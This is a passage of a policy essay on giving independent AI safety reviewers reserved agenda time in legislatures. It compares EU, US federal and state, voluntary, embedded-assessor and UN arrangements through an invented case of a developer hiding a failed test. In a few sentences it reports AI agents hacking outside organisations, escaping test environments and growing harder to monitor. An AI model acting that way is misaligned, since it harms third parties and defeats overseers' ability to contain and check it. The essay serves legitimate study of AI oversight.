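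In disputes of that kind, the best predictor of an effect is whether a committee, or another body with its own power, is willing to take the matter up. The Public Accounts Committee made Lankester's objections to the dam public, and Congress made the railways install automatic braking. Sympathetic committee chairs backed Sheehan's letter, which led to an interview but not to the answer about the testimony. Petitions on highly contested subjects have millions of signatures but no such body to take them up, and they usually fail.

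Hearings may not explain all of this pattern, because committees prefer cases that are already scandals, and a scandal might have changed the policy without a hearing. Nobody appears to have compared similar findings with and without a hearing, so the ranking rests on a handful of cases and on acceptance rates that the bodies have reason to inflate.

A committee's willingness to examine a report also depends partly on the rules. Canada's committee receives every audit report automatically, examining them is central to its work, and its chair belongs to a party that gains from finding fault with the government. An ordinary committee with a crowded timetable has none of these reasons to read a report on an AI model. Which committee receives the AI reviewers' findings may therefore matter more than whether the minister has 60 or 90 days to reply.

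## What AI safety reviewers can trigger today

Few of the rights in the last section have an equivalent for AI. Experts in Brussels can make a regulator consider a warning, and a bill in the US Congress would let some reviewers contact a cabinet secretary directly. But none of the main rules now in force lets reviewers make a legislature take up a finding. An invented case shows where a warning would go under each set of rules and who would have to answer it.

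### A missing test

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 22 February 2027, along with a public report on its risks. On 1 February, an external safety reviewer compares the draft report with the developer's internal records and finds that the draft omits a test in which the model carried out a simulated attack on an electricity company's network, although its safeguards should have made it refuse. The draft describes only the tests that the safeguards passed.

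The developer says it left the test out because the test was badly designed, which may be true. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. The reviewer thinks the test was sound but saw the records under a confidentiality agreement, and no accident has happened.

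### The EU's panel of 60

The strongest right in force belongs to the EU's scientific panel. Its 60 members began two-year terms in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most are academics, but the European Commission also lists Miles Brundage, whose work on auditing came up earlier, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets different thresholds for what the members can do:

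- 31 members, a majority of the whole panel, can send the AI Office a qualified alert
- 20 members, a third of the panel, can authorise a request for the Commission to demand information from a developer
- three members can ask for a hearing with outside parties.

Any member who hears about the missing test can start drafting an alert without permission, but the reviewer must first find a member willing to do so, much as a reviewer in Britain has to find an MP. That member then needs the votes of 30 colleagues, who have other jobs and first met in person only in November 2026. The panel may adopt rules for voting by silence, under which a proposal normally passes unless somebody objects, and this could save several days.

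Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel must also have reason to suspect that a model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or is powerful enough to count as carrying systemic risk. The second ground matters mainly for models that the Commission has not yet classified as carrying systemic risk, because classification brings extra duties, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. It would add little for a leading developer's newest model, which would normally be classified that way already.

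That leaves the first ground. The panel would have to argue that the model could help someone attack European electricity networks, because a gap in a report is not in itself a risk from a model. "Reason to suspect" is a fairly low standard, so the missing test might be enough. But the alert must also describe the relevant facts, and the reviewer may have promised the developer not to reveal them.

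Some panel members could face the same problem. The regulation bars them from working for a developer, or having a contract with one, in a way that could affect their independence. Apollo Research has a team inside OpenAI under the agreement described earlier. The Commission must judge whether an arrangement like that could affect a member's independence. Even if the Commission decides it could not, a member who learned of a missing test through embedded work might be unable to tell the other 59 members.

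### Two weeks, or longer

The AI Office has two weeks to process an alert, counted from the day it receives a complete one. If it asks the panel for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel answers. The case could therefore go like this:

- 1 February: the reviewer finds the omission.
- 8 February: 31 members vote for an alert, which would be very quick.
- 19 February: the AI Office asks for more evidence.
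- 22 February: the developer releases the model.
- 24 February: the panel answers, and the two weeks begin.
- 10 March: the AI Office has to decide.

If the panel issues an alert about records it has not seen, the AI Office could reasonably ask for evidence without intending to stall.

The panel could try to get the records first, but this would probably take longer. To request them, a rapporteur, a member whom Commission officials appoint to lead a task, needs the support of 20 members and must show that the task cannot go ahead without the records. The AI Office has two weeks to decide, again counted from when the request is complete, and must consider the developer's trade secrets. If it agrees, the developer still needs time to reply. Only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally two, may see the reply. At least 28 of the 31 members needed for an alert would therefore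 be voting on evidence they had not read.

After a successful alert, the AI Office must either use the Commission's powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act or close the alert. Those powers cover demanding documents, testing the model and asking the developer to fix, restrict or withdraw it. The regulation does not require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert, although it must give reasons for refusing a request for information. A British consumer group that makes a super-complaint about insurance has a stronger right to an explanation than 31 leading European AI experts who raise an alert.

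The AI Office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it takes any measures. The European Parliament has no role in the procedure. An MEP could ask the Commission about an alert only if they already knew it existed.

The MEP might not know that the panel has issued an alert. The regulation lists what the panel's secretariat must publish, including members' declarations of interest, the panel's opinions and recommendations, and the conclusions of hearings, but the list does not mention alerts. An alert might count as an opinion, but opinions can stay unpublished if they would reveal confidential business information.

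The right to request a hearing has the lowest threshold and the clearest promise of publicity. Three members can ask for a hearing, and if one takes place, the Commission must publish who took part and what they concluded. But the chair decides whether to pass the request on to the secretariat, which the Commission's own staff run, and nobody has to attend. Hearings are also meant to be about themes, so a session on how developers report failed tests would fit, but one about a single company's draft report probably would not.

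### An alarm nobody is known to have used

Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from the panel to monitor AI models during the year before its full powers began in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert since. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, describes the panel's recent work and mentions no alert. This is weak evidence that there have been none, because the Commission doesn't have to publish alerts.

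The Commission has acted on AI incidents anyway. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. One legal question is whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. The panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, on 9 October, and then contributed questions for the Commission to ask the two companies. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response.

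Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. So the panel has already had some influence on a serious investigation, apparently without using its formal right. But this influence depends on the Commission wanting advice. At the November meeting, members could suggest topics for future work "for discussion with the AI Office". An opposition party, by contrast, can choose the subject of an opposition day without discussing it with the government first.

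The Commission does have reasons to listen. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, so it can't examine every developer's records for omitted tests, such as failed ones. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three campaign groups, two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories complained that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and they wanted the EU to be able to check those claims, including evaluation results.

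### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American plan is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It has three sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two committees the same day, and it had got no further by early September. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

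Even if the bill passed before then, it would not help the reviewer in February. The government would have 180 days to write rules for licensing independent verification organisations. The largest developers would then have to hire one within a year of the first suitable licence being issued. To test the bill on this case, we have to assume the whole system is already running.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of external safety reviewer with very different rights. The first is an auditor who checks once a year whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework. The audit requirement would apply to developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years. The auditor reports to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the Commerce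 Department, the Attorney General and any state attorneys general who request it. If the auditor delivered a report about the missing test on 1 February, the developer could wait until 3 March to publish it, nine days after the release.

The second kind is the independent verification organisation. Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The organisation would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough, as well as whether the developer kept its promises. It would see unredacted records, so it could well be the one to find the missing test. At least every six months, it would send a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer could not rewrite it first.

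If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the organisation would have to send the developer and the department an extra report within seven days. The developer would have seven days to say what it would do, and the organisation another seven to say whether that was enough. The developer would have to send its response and the organisation's opinion to the department within 21 days of receiving the extra report. If the organisation reported on 1 February, the department would have both documents by 22 February, the day of the release. If the organisation took the full seven days to report, the department might have to wait until 1 March.

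The developer must reply, and sooner than a British consumer group would get a reply, but the department does not have to say or do anything. The release can go ahead in the meantime.

The organisation might also decide that the missing test did not matter enough to report. The bill defines acceptable precautions as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company with a useful model and one bad test result could reasonably argue that it met this standard.

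The bill does give the organisation a reason to report problems. The organisation can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to lack acceptable precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out. Lupia and McCubbins recommended a similar penalty for misleading a legislator, but the bill's penalty punishes silence rather than false alarms, so an organisation worried about its licence might report too much.

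### What Congress would hear

The bill has a faster route for emergencies. If the organisation decides that a model's weak precautions pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the release for up to 45 days with a provisional order, and for longer with a final one. This procedure has the best chance of any described here of stopping the model before 22 February.

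The threshold is very high, though. A catastrophic risk means a material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A successful attack on an electricity network could cause that much harm. But the organisation would have to conclude from one disputed test that the danger was present or impending.

Congress would hear about the case only if the Secretary acted. The Secretary must send four committees a copy of any emergency order within three days, and report to them twice a year on the department's use of its powers. The bill does not require the Secretary to tell Congress about a referral that led to no action, or to give the organisation a reason. Congress would therefore not see the cases most relevant to whether officials are ignoring warnings.

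The other two reports that Congress would get are much more general, and neither would mention the missing test. One is an annual summary of critical safety incidents with the companies' names removed. In the other, the Government Accountability Office would describe the market for verification organisations and how independent those organisations are from the industry.

The public would learn even less. The bill would require developers to publish redacted versions of the regular reports but not the extra ones, and it exempts material the department receives from freedom of information requests. If a redaction in a published report seemed too broad, the attorneys general could ask the department to review it, but the organisation that wrote the report could not.

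### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, and to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators. It does not require an audit. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

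This covers the missing test better than anything in the AI Act, because a report that leaves out the only failure could well be misleading. But the report is still a draft on 1 February. If the developer breaks the law, it does so only when it publishes the report on 22 February. Even then, it has a defence if it honestly and reasonably believed that the test was worthless. The reviewer can write to the Attorney General, who has no duty to reply.

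Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office may investigate such a report but doesn't have to. Skipping a test does not count as an incident. From 2027 the office must send the state legislature an anonymized annual summary of incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect at the start of 2027, also relies on incident reports.

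Congress has no formal role in these state systems, but it might end them. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California and New York laws and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

The ban would apply to duties on developers, so a state legislature could probably still set aside a day for reviewers to raise whatever they liked. But it could not pass a new law requiring developers to give those reviewers access or answer their criticisms, which would leave the reviewers with little to say.

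### The White House Accord

Federal policy currently relies on voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

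If the developer in the case is one of the six, it should therefore have an auditor by 1 February, and the auditor could be the one who finds the missing test. What happens next would depend on their contract. Neither deadline concerns what the auditor may tell Congress or the public, and a voluntary accord gives an auditor no legal protection against a client who objects. A sensible auditor would go to the company's board first, and the board might well correct the report. If the board sided with the managers, the auditor could resign, but would not have the right British auditors have to call a meeting and explain why.

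The accord could still be useful, because a company that has publicly promised the president an outside audit would be embarrassed to lose its auditor a few weeks later. But the White House would decide how strongly to object.

### Assessors inside the companies

Embedded assessors have good access but no formal audience, the reverse of the EU's panel. Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. The access is similar, but bank examiners report to a supervisor that can order the bank to change, and METR has no equivalent. METR can publish its findings, though, while bank examiners' findings are normally confidential.

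Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. If METR found the missing test at Anthropic, it could probably publish its conclusion that the risk report was incomplete. Anthropic might be able to remove the details of the attack, and perhaps the name of the test, much as it cut evidence from METR's October report. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish, so what could be published would depend on which reviewer made the discovery.

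OpenAI's four assessors also publish independently, within a scope agreed with the company. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A one-month delay would push publication well past 22 February. An assessor could refuse, but these pilots last weeks or months, and an assessor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to agree.

The scope of an assessor's agreement could matter even more than delay. An assessor whose agreement covers monitoring might come across the missing attack test and have no clear right to write about it. Transluce, at least, could say publicly that OpenAI had refused to widen its access.

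Of these reviewers, embedded assessors have the best chance of both seeing the records and telling the public before the release. A newspaper story on 10 February might do more to delay the model than an alert that the AI Office has until March to consider. But if the story gets little attention, no minister or regulator has to respond, and the assessor has no further step to take.

### The UN's scheduled sessions

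A United Nations arrangement looks much more like reserved time. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in resolution 79/325. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. They present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and others scheduled under the resolution for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's co-chairs can also update the full General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views.

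These sessions don't depend on an accident or on a regulator's judgement that a warning is serious. The experts also decide what their report will emphasise, within their mandate. No other AI reviewers come as close to having a fixed place on a public body's calendar.

The panel's mandate greatly limits this right. The panel brings together existing research, and its report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it cannot tell a government to delay a model. It has no access to developers' records. The reviewer could send the panel a paper about the missing test, and the next annual report might include a sentence about selective reporting, months after the model's release. Governments can listen without replying. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026.

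### The rights side by side

In the table, "bill" marks rights that would exist only if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act.

| Holder and right | Threshold | Deadline | What must follow | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU panel: qualified alert | 31 of 60 members | Two weeks from a complete alert | The AI Office takes measures or closes the alert | No clear duty to publish |
| EU panel: information request | 20 members, through a rapporteur | Two weeks from a complete request | A decision, with reasons for a refusal | Not required |
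| EU panel: hearing | Three members and the chair's agreement | None | Nothing, unless the chair agrees | Participants and conclusions |
| Compliance auditor (bill) | A yearly audit | 30 days to publish | The developer sends a redacted report to officials | Redacted report |
| Verification organisation: extra report (bill) | An earlier finding or promised fix no longer holds | Seven days to report, then 21 for the response to reach officials | The developer replies in writing | Not required |
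| Verification organisation: referral (bill) | Imminent catastrophic risk | 72 hours to refer | The Secretary of Commerce considers an order | Congress sees any order, and the public sees final ones |
| Anyone: incident report in California | A critical safety incident | None | Nothing, though the state may review it | Yearly summary without names |
| Auditor under the White House Accord | Depends on the contract | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
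| METR at Anthropic | METR's own judgement | None | Nothing | METR's report, after redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | A finding within the agreed scope | None, and OpenAI can ask for a delay | Nothing | Assessors' reports, after redactions |
| UN panel | A finding from existing research | A yearly report and up to two updates a year | Governments meet to hear it | Public report |

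## What changes when the critic is not an elected party

An opposition party gets its days in the House of Commons even if it is badly informed or wastes them. It has that right because it represents voters and could form a government, neither of which is true of AI safety reviewers. They would need another justification for the time, and which one they rely on affects who should hold the right and how easily a government could take it away.

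### Why an opposition gets its own days

Opposition days rest on the idea of loyal opposition, which is that people can try to remove a government without being disloyal to the state. The British MP John Cam Hobhouse coined the phrase "His Majesty's Opposition" as a joke in 1826. Since 1937 the state has paid a salary to the Leader of the Opposition, whose job includes arguing that the government should lose office.

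In *Political Political Theory* (2016), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that political theorists should take institutions, including loyal opposition, as seriously as social justice. *The Circumstances of Politics*, a paper on Waldron's ideas, separates substantive values, such as justice and human rights, from political values, such as civility and loyal opposition. Political values concern how people should treat one another when they disagree about justice but still have to act together. A party therefore doesn't have to prove that its policies are just before it gets a debate.

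In his 1971 chapter *Democratization and Public Opposition*, the political scientist Robert Dahl listed eight guarantees that a large democracy needs, including free expression, the right to vote and the right of political leaders to compete for support. Reserved parliamentary time helps the losers of one election compete for support before the next, though it is not on Dahl's list.

The argument for opposition days can be set out in four premises:

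1. The opposition speaks for a large number of voters whose side lost.
2. Those voters can punish it at the next election if it uses the time badly.
3. It may govern next, so it has a reason not to demand things that it could not deliver.
4. Today's ministers may be in opposition after the next election, so they have a reason to leave the days alone.

None of these premises requires the opposition to be right about anything, and they are only roughly true. Webber (2016) argues in *Loyal opposition and the political constitution* that seeking office both helps and complicates the opposition's criticism. A party that wants power will look hard for the government's mistakes, but it will also be tempted to exaggerate them. In *Reflections on Opposition in Western Democracies*, Dahl found little agreement, even among democrats, on how much opposition is desirable and of what kinds.

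### What reviewers lack

Nobody elects METR or Apollo Research, and the people whom AI could harm cannot replace them, though their staff might say that they speak for those people. Reviewers answer to their boards and funders, and to other researchers who can damage their reputations. They will also never have to carry out their own advice, so a reviewer can recommend a year of extra testing without having to explain the delay to voters or shareholders.

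Kirshner's *It's the State, not Parties* defines legitimate opposition as seeking formal power through a regular, peaceful contest with rules. Reviewers don't seek formal power, so they are not an opposition in this sense, however critical they are.

Dahl compared political systems by how far people can contest what the government does and by what share of the population can take part. Reserved time for reviewers would add to contestation but do almost nothing for participation, because few people could become AI reviewers. Reviewers fit better under one of Dahl's eight guarantees, that citizens have alternative sources of information.

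Not seeking office gives a reviewer some advantages. A party tends to pick subjects that win votes, but a reviewer could spend a whole session on a fault in monitoring software that no voter has heard of.

The fourth premise also fails almost completely for reviewers. Suppose that opposition days cause a party 2 units of trouble for each year it governs and bring it 3 units of benefit for each year in opposition. The party gains overall if it expects to spend more than 40 per cent of its time in opposition, which many parties do. Now suppose that reviewers' days cause a governing party the same trouble. A party in opposition would still benefit from watching experts criticise ministers, but less than from choosing the subject itself, so perhaps by only 1 unit a year. To gain overall, it would have to expect to spend more than two-thirds of its time in opposition. The numbers are invented,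 but small parties would probably defend reviewers' days more reliably than parties that usually govern, which are the ones with the power to abolish them.

### What only reviewers know

An alternative justification for giving reviewers the time is that they know things legislators cannot find out for themselves. An MP can learn about hospital waiting lists from constituents, but not about a failed test recorded only in a developer's internal files.

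This argument supports letting reviewers choose the subject as well as giving them a right to be heard. Legislators can already invite reviewers whenever they want advice, but in the invented case of the missing test, a committee that had never heard of the test would not know to ask about it. Reviewers who know about a problem therefore have to be able to raise it themselves.

If AI safety reviewers get reserved agenda time because they know things that legislators don't, nuclear engineers, epidemiologists and actuaries could claim it on the same grounds, and no parliament could give a day to each of them. Supporters would have to show that AI is unusual, perhaps because it changes so quickly and because a few companies hold so much of the evidence. Both are true in 2026 but may not stay true, so a scheme based on them should probably expire unless the legislature renews it.

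Second, a reviewer's claim to the time depends on their access. A reviewer who has read a developer's records knows far more than MPs do, but one who has read only its published reports may know little more than a good journalist. On this argument, a small team working inside a company would have a better claim than a famous professor outside it.

Knowing the facts doesn't give anyone special authority over what to do about them. A reviewer may be the best person to report that a safeguard failed in three tests out of ten. But whether to delay the model depends on how much risk people should accept for its benefits, and on that question an MP's opinion counts for at least as much as the reviewer's. If reviewers are given reserved time because of their expertise, they should therefore begin with a finding rather than a demand for a particular law.

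### Citizens as editors

The philosopher Philip Pettit compares voters in a democracy to authors of government policy, but argues that citizens also need to act as its editors by challenging particular decisions between elections. Otherwise, officials could use their power over people without having to take those people's interests into account. An effective challenge needs a decision with stated reasons that people can dispute, a channel for the complaint, and a forum that will hear it properly.

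AI policy has some channels for reporting problems, such as California's incident reports, but very few forums that have to hear a complaint in public, and reserved agenda time would create one.

Pettit's argument gives the right to citizens, though, not experts. A reviewer could claim to act for citizens, much as an ombudsman does when investigating complaints against public bodies. But an ombudsman starts from the public's complaints, while AI reviewers would mostly choose their own subjects. To rely on Pettit's argument, reviewers would need some way for the public to send them concerns, and a duty to consider those concerns.

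Another difficulty, though less serious than it looks, is that reviewers would often complain about a company's decision, whereas contesting decisions is mainly a check on government. But Pettit also worries about private power, and a government that chooses not to regulate a company has made a decision that citizens can contest.

Independent AI safety reviewers would resemble an opposition party less than they would resemble the bodies that the constitutional lawyers Tarunabh Khaitan and Mark Tushnet have written about. Khaitan calls these bodies guarantor institutions. They include electoral commissions and anti-corruption agencies, and each protects a constitutional rule that politicians cannot be trusted to protect by themselves. Tushnet stresses conflicts of interest. For example, a governing party that ran elections would be tempted to run them in its own favour, so many constitutions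 give the job to someone else.

Whether AI safety belongs on this list depends on how serious ministers' conflicts of interest are. Ministers want investment from AI companies, and their departments use the companies' models. But they also want investment from carmakers, and most countries are content to leave car safety to an ordinary regulator. The rule to be guaranteed is also less clear for AI safety than for elections, because people disagree a great deal about how safe an AI model should be, while nearly everyone agrees that votes should be counted honestly.

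The argument is much stronger when the government is at fault, for example if ministers ignored a warning from their own testers or bought a model that had failed its tests. The conflict of interest is then obvious, and the complaint doesn't depend on how much risk one considers acceptable. A right limited to such cases would be narrower than an opposition day, which can be about anything, but it would be easier to justify.

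### Experts whom voters cannot remove

Opponents can object that a legislature's time belongs to the public, and that reserved sessions would give some of it to people voters cannot remove. The U.S. Supreme Court expressed the general worry in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), reasoning that when officials use power badly, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". If a reviewer wasted a day on a false alarm, voters might have no clear way to hold the reviewer accountable.

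Supporters can reply that a right to raise a subject gives reviewers no power to decide it. Waldron, one of the best-known critics of letting unelected judges strike down laws, objects to judicial review as a way of making final decisions. After a reviewers' session, elected members could still vote against everything they had heard, or not vote at all.

The reply is correct about decisions, but supporters can't use it to dismiss the objection altogether, because their own case depends on control of the agenda being a real form of power. If it is, it matters who gets the reserved time. The House of Commons sits on roughly 150 days a year, so three reviewers' days would take up about 2 per cent of its time, which elected members would otherwise have used.

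Giving reviewers 2 per cent of agenda time seems tolerable if the legislature can take it back. Voters can't remove an individual reviewer, but they can elect members who promise to end the scheme. They have roughly the same control over the head of Britain's National Audit Office, and few people call that official's independence undemocratic. But MPs choose which audit reports get a hearing, and they would have no such choice on reviewers' days. The objection that reviewers are unelected therefore has some force even against a small scheme, and it would be decisive against one that let reviewers vote or delay a model's release.

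### A minority of whom?

Opposition days protect a minority. That justification may not apply to reviewers' days, because polls in 2026 show majorities worried about AI, and most people may already share the reviewers' concerns.

There are several groups within which safety critics may be outnumbered, and each suggests a different holder for the right:

- Among experts, they may be a minority of those who study AI. The natural holder would be a dissenting group on an official panel.
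- In industry, the people who test models are far fewer than those who build and sell them. This favours embedded assessors, or perhaps a developer's own safety staff.
- In government, officials who worry about safety may lose arguments to departments that want growth. This favours a public testing body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, provided that it could speak without a minister's permission.

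Reserving time for the public would address a different problem, a majority that cannot get its way. People usually choose a party for its policies on many subjects at once, so a government can win an election even if most voters disagree with it on AI. The best holder of the time would then be a citizens' assembly drawn by lot, or a petition system with a guaranteed debate, with experts appearing as witnesses.

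Reviewers can't claim a mandate from polls about AI. Someone who tells a pollster that they worry about AI may be thinking of their job, their children's homework, faked videos or human extinction, so a reviewer who wants to talk about monitoring autonomous agents can't assume that a majority cares about that topic. Worry can also be widespread but shallow, if most people agree that AI is moving too fast but hardly anyone changes their vote because of it.

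Reviewers' claim to be a minority is probably strongest in industry, because the company can often stop them from telling the public what they know. Critics in the other groups can at least publish their views.

### Three other claimants for the day

A rule that gives time to AI safety reviewers has to work for people its supporters would rather not hear from. Suppose a legislature has one reserved day to assign and three other groups apply for it.

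The first group consists of scientists who work for AI developers. They know the models better than any outsider, but that is not enough reason to give them the day. In the 1950s, American cigarette companies set up a research committee that paid for some respectable science, and used it to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. The scientists were qualified, but the companies decided which research to pay for and how to use it.

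It would be better to ask whether an interested party could have prevented each statement than to ban industry links, because a ban would exclude too many good reviewers. A company's own scientists usually fail this test, because their employer can tell them not to speak. METR would be independent enough to present its conclusions about Anthropic, which Anthropic can't veto, but not its write-up on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had to approve.

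The second group is a dissenting third of an official panel. On the EU's scientific panel this would be 20 of the 60 members. Suppose these 20 think their colleagues exaggerate the dangers, and want the day to argue that mandatory testing wastes money. Many supporters of reserved time would hate this, but they have no principled way to refuse, because the 20 passed the same checks of expertise and independence as the other members. Admitting only dissenters who were more alarmed than the majority would mean selecting them for their conclusions.

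A government could appoint enough friendly members to a panel to control how it uses its reserved day, so the appointment rules matter.

The third group belongs to a discredited profession. Britain's Faculty of Homeopathy, incorporated by an Act of Parliament in 1950, trains doctors and other health professionals and offers professional qualifications. In 2010 a Commons committee concluded that homeopathic remedies work no better than placebos. The Faculty would still pass most tests of credentials and independence, because it has a long history and few people would suspect it of being a front for drug companies.

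The rule could exclude a group without simply declaring it wrong by relying on what happens when other people check its findings. The test would be whether researchers who expected a different result have repeated the work and confirmed the finding. This still requires judgement, but statisticians with no stake in the subject could provide it, and they could apply the test equally to alarming and reassuring findings. A finding too new for anyone to have repeated could still be presented if the holder of the agenda time let a second reviewer check it before the session.

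AI safety would do well on this test in some areas and badly in others. If a reviewer finds a way past a model's safeguards, anyone with the same access can try it, but nobody can check a forecast that AI will escape human control within ten years by repeating it. Some of the most important warnings would therefore fail the test, though a legislature might reasonably want to hear them anyway. It could admit forecasts if the reviewer states what evidence would count against them and by when. Homeopaths could use this rule too, but they would have to name a trial that would prove them wrong, and many such trials already exist.

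### Whom a government can dismiss

A government can't dismiss the opposition. It can often choose the date of an election, and a majority of MPs can suspend a member for misconduct, but only voters can take away an opposition party's seats. If the party's leader resigns, it chooses another and keeps its opposition days.

Official reviewers have much less protection than an elected party. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, examined major hacks and recommended ways to prevent more. In January 2025 it was investigating Salt Typhoon, a China-backed group that had broken into nine American telecommunications companies. On 20 January, the day President Trump returned to office, the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including the board's. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the memo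 ordering this cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources".

A dismissed member quoted in Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) said the board had taken a few years to settle how to run an investigation. An earlier member thought any replacements would probably have to start from scratch. A former adviser to the department predicted in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that the new committees would tell it what it wanted to hear. A new administration may have good reasons to want new advisers, but this one could have appointed them without interrupting an investigation.

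In March the Department of Homeland Security announced that it would abolish several of its advisory committees. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*, they included the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board.

An executive order had created the cyber board, so its members lacked the statutory protection that inspectors general have. By law, the president must give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, along with a substantive, case-specific reason. On 24 January Trump fired 17 of them without notice. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and that the firings covered all but two of the cabinet agencies' inspectors. The power to send Congress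 a seven-day letter about an agency is of little use if the president can remove an inspector before they write it.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board most resembles a panel of AI reviewers. It examines whether counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights, and it advises the president and Congress but can't issue orders. On 21 January the White House told two board members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days. They refused, and Trump, who had nominated both in 2018, fired them. They argued that their removal would leave the board with too few members to act.

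### What the courts decided

The dismissed officials went to court, and so did members of more powerful agencies whom Trump had fired.

| Officials | Limits on removal in the statute | Main ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | 30 days' notice to Congress, with specific reasons | September 2025: the president broke the law, but the inspectors stay out |
| Privacy board members | None stated | July 2025: an appeal court suspends a ruling that had reinstated them |
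| Federal Trade Commission members | Only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | June 2026: the limits are unconstitutional |
| Federal Reserve governors | Only for cause | June 2026: Governor Lisa Cook keeps her post for now |

Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law by firing the inspectors, but she did not reinstate them, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). If she had, the president could have given the proper notice and removed them 30 days later. He had already nominated replacements at four agencies, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. In July 2026 the two sides were still preparing to argue over what other remedy the inspectors might get. A notice period evidently gives Congress time to object but doesn't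 protect the person who receives the notice.

The privacy board members did better at first, when Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May 2025 that their removal was illegal. The law on the board had no provision on removal, but Walton thought that Congress had meant the board to be independent. Otherwise, its members would be "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee (quoted in The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*).

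Six weeks later, in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the D.C. Circuit suspended Walton's order during the government's appeal. The judges thought the government was likely to win, because Congress must use very clear language to restrict removal. Courts have occasionally read a restriction into a law that doesn't state one, but only for bodies that decide cases as a court does. The privacy board only analyses and advises. This reasoning is bad for AI reviewers, since most of them would also only analyse and advise.

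The appeal then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Slaughter*. In November 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging the judges to side with the board. Even a complete victory can no longer put Felten back, because he could have served only until 29 January 2026 at the latest, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. A government that illegally removes a critic may need only to keep the case going until the critic's term ends.

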